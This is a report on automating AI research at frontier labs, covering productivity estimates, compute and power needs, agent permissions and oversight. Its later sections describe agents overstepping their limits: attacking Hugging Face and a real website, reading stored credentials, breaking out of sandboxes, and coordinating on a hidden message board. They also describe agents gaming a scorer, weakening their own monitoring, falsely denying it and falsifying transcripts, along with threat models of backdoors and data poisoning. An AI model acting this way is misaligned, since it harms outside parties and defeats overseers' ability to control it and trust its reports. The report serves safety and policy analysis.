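The real gain could easily be lower than 1.56. If people spend nine hours reviewing the AI's code, the project takes 73 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.37. Companies also report the share of lines that AI writes rather than the share of coding time those lines used to take. If the AI writes the easiest 90 per cent of the lines, and they used to take only half of the coding time, it saves 20 hours and the speed-up is at most 1.25. At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew.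 Its staff also come up with more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

The gain could also be higher, because the calculation holds everything else fixed. AI also helps with some of the other 60 hours, for example by monitoring training runs or analysing results. And when code takes less work to write, researchers can try things they would once have dismissed as too much effort. The 1.56 shows how little can be concluded from the 90 per cent alone, but these effects mean it is not a forecast of how fast a company will move.

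Extra code may also be less valuable than the existing code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has guessed that engineers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value.

Even a reliable figure for staff productivity would not show how fast AI improves, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress through more productive staff would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observes, or about fortyfold if the starting point is the fourfold gain in the March poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. On that view, a true fourfold gain would nearly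 double the pace of progress and bring advanced AI much sooner, which is a strong reason to doubt the poll's figure.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* takes the more direct approach of measuring the models, tracking the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks. That score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years examined as in the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Automated coding is unlikely to be the cause, because Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. For any later acceleration, it would also be hard to separate the effect of automation from the effects of better methods and more chips.

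### Indicators that would be more informative

Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed fourteen indicators in March 2026. Some measure how much research AI does, and others measure the pace of progress or how well people oversee the work. The table compares these indicators with what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. It draws on the companies' posts and on *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), which lists the kinds of figures each company has reported. "Not listed" means the paper's list has no clear match for that indicator.

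| Indicator | What it measures | Published by Anthropic or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI scores on AI research tasks | Yes |
| Team comparisons | How people, AI and mixed teams do on the same tasks | In part; Anthropic compares Claude with a skilled person on one test |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage that a company's safeguards catch | Not listed |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or game scores | Yes, in reports on new models |
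| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Not listed |
| Staff views | Reported AI use and productivity | Yes |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as starting a large training run | Not listed |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including oversight | OpenAI, in November |
| Defects | Share of AI-produced work with faults, by level of oversight | Not listed |
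| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research | Individual incidents |
| Research staff | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Not listed |
| Use of compute | Division of computing power among activities | Anthropic, for one week in July |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of all research spending | In part; OpenAI compares agent use with labour costs |
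| Permissions | Actions that AI may take, and the approval each one needs | Not listed |

The companies mostly publish figures their systems already record, such as those on code, tokens and experiments. Several of the missing indicators would require someone to make a judgement. To report AI's part in high-stakes decisions, a company would have to choose which decisions count and then ask the people who made them. To report defects, it would have to recheck finished work for faults that reviewers missed.

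Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together, because each can be misleading on its own. A company that spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75 per cent. If the share rises to 85 per cent, AI may be replacing researchers, or the company may have bought more chips for a larger training run. A fall in the number of researchers at the same time would make the first explanation more likely. A growing role for AI in major decisions would be more worrying if defects were also increasing.

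Some of these figures would reveal trade secrets, so the same paper suggests that companies report them confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. It names high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and capital share as good candidates for this. Reporting is still mostly voluntary, though there are proposals to make it compulsory.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which any of these figures would trigger limits on automation. Anthropic has not committed, for example, to slowing down or adding reviewers if the share of research led by Claude rises from 26 to 60 per cent.

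## The compute and electricity that automated research needs

A company that hands its research to agents needs chips to run the agents, run the experiments they propose, and train the finished model at full scale. It also uses the same supply of chips to serve its customers. Rough published estimates suggest that a leading company could already run many more research agents than it has human researchers. It is much less certain that the company would have enough chips to test the agents' ideas.

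### How companies divide their chips

The final training run takes a small part of research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6 per cent of this, roughly $500 million, went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, machine-written training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

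Final runs also took a minority of research spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their figures when they went public: 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments as jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took about a tenth of research compute, then of every 100 chips OpenAI used in 2025, about 50 served customers, 45 did experiments and other research, and 5 did final training runs. Anthropic gave research a slightly larger share than OpenAI did. Based on press reports of the company's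 finances, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

None of these figures shows how much compute research agents use, and most of the growth in their use came later, in 2026. OpenAI's numbers for August 2026 allow a rough estimate. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day and the top tenth more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940. If OpenAI had 2,000 people in its research organisation and they averaged $2,000 a day, they would use $1 billion of inference over 250 working days. That is 2 per cent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The true share would be lower, because the $2,000 is based on what customers pay rather than what the inference costs OpenAI.

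So running the agents was probably still a minor use of OpenAI's chips last summer. That may soon change, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Five more doublings would turn 2 per cent into 64 per cent. Unless growth slows within months, running the agents will start to leave fewer chips for experiments and customers.

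Companies can move chips between research projects quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the chips that Astra-class models lost.

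Taking chips away from customers is harder, because customers pay for the rest of the chips. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). A company that moved all its inference chips to research would need investors to cover the lost income.

### How many AI researchers the chips could run

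Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, a single company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They divide the number of tokens the company can generate in a day by the number an agent needs to do one day of a researcher's work.

For the first number, they estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. The second comes from METR's RE-Bench, in which models generated about 5 × 10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The calculation is then:

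10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers if a day's work takes 5 × 10^5 tokens. The token count could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level agent would cost no more to run than today's agents, which could easily be wrong. A better model might be larger or need to reason for longer before each step, and if a day of its work cost ten times as much, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 2 million. In favour of the assumption, the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, partly because hardware became cheaper. But those falls are for a fixed level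 of performance, and a company automating its research would probably want to use its newest model, which tends to be expensive.

The token count is also doubtful, because agents now work very differently from those first tested on RE-Bench. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran 100 coding agents at once for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. That is about 200 million tokens per agent per day, or 400 times the RE-Bench figure.

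The two counts are not directly comparable. Steinberger's agents averaged about 79,000 tokens per request, far more than a model normally writes in one step. Most of these tokens were probably input, since an agent resends its instructions and the record of its work to the model at every step. Reading a token takes much less computing time than writing one, so putting 200 million into the formula would greatly underestimate the size of the workforce.

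Comparing costs gives a better check. Steinberger's monthly bill was $1.3 million, and The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost of each agent at about $13,000 a month, or $3,000 without a setting that makes the model respond faster. The lower figure is $100 a day, or about $33 per eight-hour shift if the agents ran around the clock. At that rate, half of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget, which is $25 billion or $68 million a day, would buy about 2 million shifts a day.

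OpenAI's own researchers seem to spend more per agent-workday. Their average of at least $940 a day bought 3.1 agent-workdays, so each cost at least $300, and $68 million would buy at most about 225,000. Both checks use customer prices, which are presumably well above what the company pays to run the chips, so the true numbers of agent-workdays should be higher. An agent-workday may also contain much more or much less than one day of human work.

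At current costs, then, the workforce is more likely to number in the hundreds of thousands or low millions than 20 million. Even 225,000 agents would outnumber a research staff of 2,000 by more than a hundred to one, and a company could keep 90% of its inference chips for customers and still run over 20,000 agents. The number should also rise quickly as hardware improves. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

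The calculation does not account for whether the extra researchers would be useful. Many would have the same ideas, and some research has to be done in sequence. They would also need compute to run their experiments.

### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce experiments

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of that capacity, about 870,000, would give each of 2,000 human researchers the equivalent of 435 H100s. If 20 million AI researchers shared it instead, there would be one chip for every 23 of them, or about an hour of chip time a day each.

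At the speed the ZGCM team recorded, each of its six small attention trials took about 290 chip-hours. An AI researcher with one chip-hour a day would need more than nine months to test one design. If the workforce were 225,000, each researcher would have nearly four chips and could finish the test in about three days.

In practice, a company would have the agents argue over which experiments to run, then give its chips to the best experiments instead of dividing the chips equally. So the question is how much research improves when a company has vastly more thinking but the same number of experiments.

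Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is 2 and researchers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company will use about 20 per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the ratio stays fixed. A company with ten taxis, for example, can send out only ten at a time, even if it has a hundred drivers. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output.

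The difference is enormous when one input grows a hundredfold. Economists often model research effort F with the formula

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. Take γ as one half, start with one unit of each input, and then raise labour to 100 units while compute stays at one. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is one half, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of additional labour would ever take it past double.

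Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how companies had behaved. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, including headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute that went into training. They then estimated the equation

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

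where H is the number of staff, w their wage and r the price of compute. The equation shows how far companies shifted from people to chips as chips became cheaper relative to people.

In this baseline version, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But raw compute may be the wrong input to measure, because the amount used for an impressive experiment in 2016 is trivial next to the amount used for a 2024 model, and researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the model they are building. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest training runs. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and large experiments almost perfect complements.

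The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose the price of a calculation halves while the leading model grows to need ten times as many calculations. Compute is now half as expensive, but an experiment at the leading model's scale costs five times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the baseline version, compute was getting cheaper, so companies were shifting money towards it as buyers do with substitutes. In the second version, the large experiments they used it for were getting more expensive, so the growing share suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

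Both numbers rest on a questionable assumption. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute that year as on final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio were constant, because a constant factor drops out of the equation, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption is especially damaging to the second version, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because it amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant, which makes it hard to learn from the data how companies trade off experiments against people.

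The baseline result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the critical threshold of 1, although with a standard error of 0.10 the true value might well be 1. They also note that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

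Even a precise estimate would be based on companies with hundreds or thousands of human researchers, and it might not hold for a company with a hundred times as many AI researchers and the same chips. The study is valuable mainly because it shows that the disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

Whitfill and Wu conclude that if experiments have to grow, better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. They find this implausible, partly because progress would then explode even with a fixed human staff. If experiments don't have to grow, an explosion is possible, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

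### Ways around the shortage

Researchers already avoid most large experiments by extrapolating from small ones. They train a series of small models, plot how the loss falls as the models grow, and extend the curve. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn the same thing from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would use. A fixed advantage doesn't change their conclusion, because the small experiments would still have to grow in proportion to the largest models. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to escape the bottleneck.

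Experiments on small models might help, but they can reveal only so much. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A company that tested it only on very small models might have rejected it. Such mistakes are likely to become more common as the gap between the test and the final run grows.

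AI agents could also run considerably more experiments on the same hardware by catching bugs before a job starts, stopping hopeless runs early and keeping chips busy overnight. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their theoretical speed in pre-training, and experiments generally use chips less efficiently than final runs. Raising utilisation from 15 to 30 per cent would double the number of experiments, but a company can make that gain only once, and utilisation can never exceed 100 per cent.

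More efficient training algorithms have no such ceiling in sight, but they may help less than expected. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for the final training run, and a company will usually use the savings to train a bigger final model. Its experiments then have to grow too, so it can run no more of them than before. The company could instead keep its largest model the same size and run more experiments, and it would have good reason to do so if it were short of experiments.

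Some improvements need hardly any experiments. An agent can rewrite a GPU kernel, check that its outputs are unchanged and time it, all within seconds. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Researchers can also improve a finished model through post-training or better tools, without repeating the expensive pre-training. In certain settings, some AI systems already predict better than human experts which ideas will work, and such predictions would let a company skip many experiments that would fail.

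These routes are promising, but nobody has shown how much they can achieve. Many small gains in speed add up, but the biggest advances in AI have often been new methods whose value became clear only when someone trained a large model.

Companies with few chips offer some evidence of how much compute AI research needs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI notes that a compute shortage makes it harder to run experiments, but that companies can partly compensate by using their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. However, a company that is catching up can learn from published papers or train on a leading model's output, and so avoid experiments that others have already run. A leading company with automated researchers couldn't do this, so these examples are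 weaker evidence of its compute needs than they look.

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and expects that it may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. That seems likely, because a company short of labour can run more agents until it runs short of chips.

### From chips to electricity

OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes. That is about 1.1 kilowatts for each of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents. In 2023, it had 0.2 gigawatts and 103,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.9 kilowatts each, so newer hardware does much more computing with the same power.

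If half of OpenAI's capacity, 0.95 gigawatts, could run 20 million AI researchers, each would need about 48 watts, roughly what a laptop uses. A million would need 48 megawatts, as much as about 37,000 American homes. At the low end of Chan, Winter and colleagues' range, the same chips would run only 2 million researchers, so a million would need 475 megawatts.

Costs like those of OpenAI's agents in August 2026 would raise the figure further. At $300 per agent-workday, a million agents would cost about $110 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's compute budget. Even if the true cost were half the customer price, the agents would use about as much compute as the whole company, which would require gigawatts of power. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of at least forty, almost entirely because it is uncertain how much computing a day of research takes.

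Experiments could easily need more electricity than the AI researchers running them. Giving each of the million researchers one H100-equivalent for experiments would take 1.1 gigawatts, over twenty times the central estimate for running the researchers. If the researchers turn out to need little power, most of an automated laboratory's electricity will go to experiments.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the leading developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that every company's hardware needed 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, as OpenAI's did, so its figures for the others are rough.

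| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90 per cent range | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.7 GW |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.3 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.1 GW |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.7 GW |

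These are totals for each company, usually spread over many sites. As of November 2026, the largest single AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Getting more power

A company that wants more chips than its buildings can power has to wait for new sites, which can take years, so Anthropic has to plan far ahead. In its prospectus, it listed $542 billion to $567 billion of commitments for future compute and infrastructure. Of this, $417 billion is for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, and the remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic has also begun to lease its own data centres, for which its partners find the land and electricity.

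A rich company can get chips sooner by paying to use ones that someone else already has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute on chips that SpaceX owns. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

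This growth can't continue indefinitely, because the leading companies would eventually be using most of the world's AI chips. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world adds chips and the electricity to run them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so even this slower rate is fast compared with most industries.

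Local opposition in the United States could slow data centre construction. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

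A town that rejects a data centre doesn't reduce the number of chips already running, and the developer may build somewhere else. The votes would matter more if they spread to whole states or led to national limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that disruption caused by AI could lead to badly designed measures such as a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow AI research, but would also prevent people from using that computing power for other things. IFP wants Congress to secure enough electricity for AI and make sure companies can build data centres, alongside measures to manage the risks of automated research.

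Better software can let a company run more agents without new chips, buildings or electricity. If researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computing, the company can run twice as many agents on its existing chips as soon as the new code works. To double the number of agents with hardware alone, it would have to buy as many chips again and find power for them.

Software has also been improving faster than the supply of chips has grown. Chan, Winter and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months, a reduction of a bit over sixfold a year. A ban on new data centres would therefore not directly affect software improvements, the fastest-growing part of AI progress.

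Researchers made these software gains while companies were rapidly adding chips, and some of the gains may have depended on the extra chips, either to find new methods or to make them worth using. The historical rate may therefore considerably overstate how fast software would improve if the supply of chips and electricity stopped growing.

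## The information and permissions that research agents need

To improve a company's next model, an agent needs to be able to read the training code and start experiments, as well as have enough chips. To complete a project, it needs roughly the same access as a senior researcher. That access would also let it sabotage the research or help someone steal it. In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real computer systems that the companies had not meant them to access.

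### What an agent has to read and do

An agent needs to read the company's source code to do work such as speeding up a training program. If it can't also edit the code, a person has to make every change it suggests. But an agent that can edit code can also plant bugs. In an April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists code backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, among the ways a model could cause serious harm from inside an organisation. A later model with harmful goals could use such a backdoor.

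An agent needs access to the training data to filter out bad documents or trace a model's odd behaviour to the texts it learned from. If it can also add to the data, it can influence the next model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that write large amounts of training text with dangerous knowledge or goals embedded in it. Reviewers could easily miss such text, because 42 million tokens of it, or about 400 novels, would make up only a thousandth of one per cent of ZGCM-1's general training data.

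Access to records of past experiments lets an agent avoid repeating work, which matters a great deal if chips are scarce. The records also sum up what the company has learned, which makes them a target for theft. An agent that can edit them could falsify the results of a safety test.

An agent can do a lot of testing by sending a model questions and reading the answers. But it needs direct access to the model's weights, the file of trained parameters, to fine-tune the model, compress it or study its internal workings. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the company's safeguards.

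Most of this work also requires credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give a program access to storage or a computing cluster. Without them, an agent can't fetch a dataset or submit a job. But a credential usually gives an agent more access than its task requires, and when many agents share one, the company can't easily tell which agent used it.

An agent needs permission to start training runs, or every experiment has to wait for a person. With that permission, it might use the chips for something else, such as researching how to evade the company's monitors. Clymer and colleagues want companies to be able to detect such misuse, which could be hard to notice in a large company. Even 0.1% of OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 would be about 870 H100-equivalents, enough to run one of the ZGCM team's small attention trials about 70 times a day.

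Finally, an agent needs tools that connect to other systems, at least to install software and read new papers. The same connections could carry stolen files out of the company or let the agent attack someone else's computers.

### Agents as insiders

Much of computer security is designed to keep outsiders out, but an agent with this access is already inside, and its harmful actions may look like ordinary work. A researcher or an agent that copies a model to another cluster may be preparing to run an experiment or to steal the model. The EU's Code of Practice accordingly counts models among possible insider threats.

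*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model used inside a company may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get.

In some ways an agent is easier to supervise than an employee. A company can record every command the agent runs and often read its written reasoning, a level of monitoring most employees wouldn't accept. But a company can't deter an agent by threatening it with dismissal or prison. And if a model tends to misuse its access, thousands of copies may share that tendency, whereas one employee's dishonesty is little evidence that the others are dishonest.

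### Why theft would do more damage

A stolen model normally goes out of date within months unless the thief has researchers who can improve it. Clymer and colleagues point out that if the model can do AI research itself, the thief doesn't need talented human researchers. A model that copied itself out of the company could also keep improving itself if it found enough computing power.

Clymer and colleagues define "little compute" for an AI reaching catastrophic capabilities as up to 100 times what leading developers use for training. A small criminal group would not have that much, so the most worrying thieves are governments and rival companies that already have large data centres.

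Research results are harder to protect than weights because they are much smaller. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of ZGCM-1 take up about 15 gigabytes, and those of a frontier model far more, so an alarm for unusually large uploads might detect a theft. But the ZGCM team's finding about which attention design to use fits in a sentence. If agents make research labour cheap and experiments remain scarce, a stolen list of failed experiments would keep a rival from using its own limited experiments to repeat them.

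Clymer and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop models that try to copy themselves and attackers with the resources of a state. In 2025 they expected this to require years of work and much stronger measures than leading AI companies were using.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release.

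OpenAI's technical report records that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 19 July, five agents used what other agents had left behind to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

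The message board began with an ordinary permission, a shared login to an internal package server that OpenAI gave agents so they could install software packages. In May, the agents started leaving each other notes on the server, which the login allowed them to do without breaking into anything. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the agents but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server crashed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared login from new work, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

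OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the motive for the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than steal answers. METR's explanation fits better, because the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

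Impossible tasks made this worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

The lack of malice is only partly reassuring, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A company can't rely on an agent's scruples to protect its systems if another agent can persuade the first to ignore them.

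OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. The agents ran without the instructions and software that surround its models in public products. These safeguards can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident, so they might do worse against a new kind of incident.

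The outside investigation was also limited to three researchers spending six days at OpenAI, and its scope excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different copies of the records.

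### Later cases and Anthropic's models

OpenAI disclosed two more cases in October. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence could explain why an agent removed an obstacle, but it doesn't explain the denial very well. An agent with no means of changing the monitoring can't weaken it by misreading an instruction.

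Anthropic searched old transcripts and found that a misconfigured test had given open internet access to models that had been told they were in a simulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that models had this unintended access 141,006 times before Anthropic noticed.

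Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because each model worked alone and kept to its assigned exercise. The false information about a simulation only partly explains their behaviour. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

In tests, newer Claude models reached outside their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, less often. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often the models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected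 it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Even rare unwanted actions add up when agents make millions of requests. In monitored use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, and all of them were aimed at finishing the user's task. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, the 7.6 million requests from Peter Steinberger's agents would include 760 unwanted actions.

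### Narrow or broad permission

Security engineers usually recommend least privilege, which means giving each user only the access that the current task requires. A research agent might get access to one folder of code, one dataset and 300 chip-hours until Friday. This limits the damage if the agent misbehaves or someone steals its credentials. If the agent had broad access that didn't expire, a single mistake could affect most of the company's research.

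Nobody knows in advance exactly what information and permissions a research task will require. Claude found the cause of Anthropic's crashing training jobs quickly partly because an engineer had let it look around the computers. If it had needed approval for each new log or machine, waiting would have used up much of the time saved.

Approving requests by hand would also overwhelm the staff. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, each agent asks for permission 20 times a day, and a person needs two minutes to decide. That would take about 1,700 people working full time, so most decisions have to be automatic. OpenAI has a system in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permission. In preliminary experiments, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July transcripts tested. It could also make mistakes, but a dangerous action would have to get past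 both models.

A sensible compromise is to let agents read fairly widely but change very little without approval. This protects the code, data and monitoring from sabotage while letting agents investigate problems. It does less to prevent theft, so an agent that can read valuable material should have little or no internet access. Stix and colleagues propose a similar rule for access to the models, with tiers based on what each user needs.

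Narrow permissions also offer much less protection if agents can pool them. In July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for all the other agents. A company that limits each agent separately also has to control what agents can pass to each other, including through shared services that nobody thinks of as communication channels.

OpenAI tightened access after the incident. It barred high-risk work from direct internet access, allowed other research to use a controlled web service only case by case, and moved the weights of the research model and related models into restricted storage. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI describes the cost and the delays to its research as significant.

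Anthropic's controls also had gaps. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), which cites the company's August risk report, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. A misused permission could do some of the most damage on those clusters.

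## What people need in order to oversee automated research

Even an agent with narrow permissions can misuse them, so people also need to be able to find out what agents did and stop them. This requires records of the agents' actions, agent reasoning that people can read, reviewers with enough skill and time, the authority to stop a run, and a channel to people outside the company. Leading companies had some of each by late 2026. But agents already produce far more work than people can read, and some of the evidence that reviewers depend on is becoming less reliable.

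### Records of what agents did

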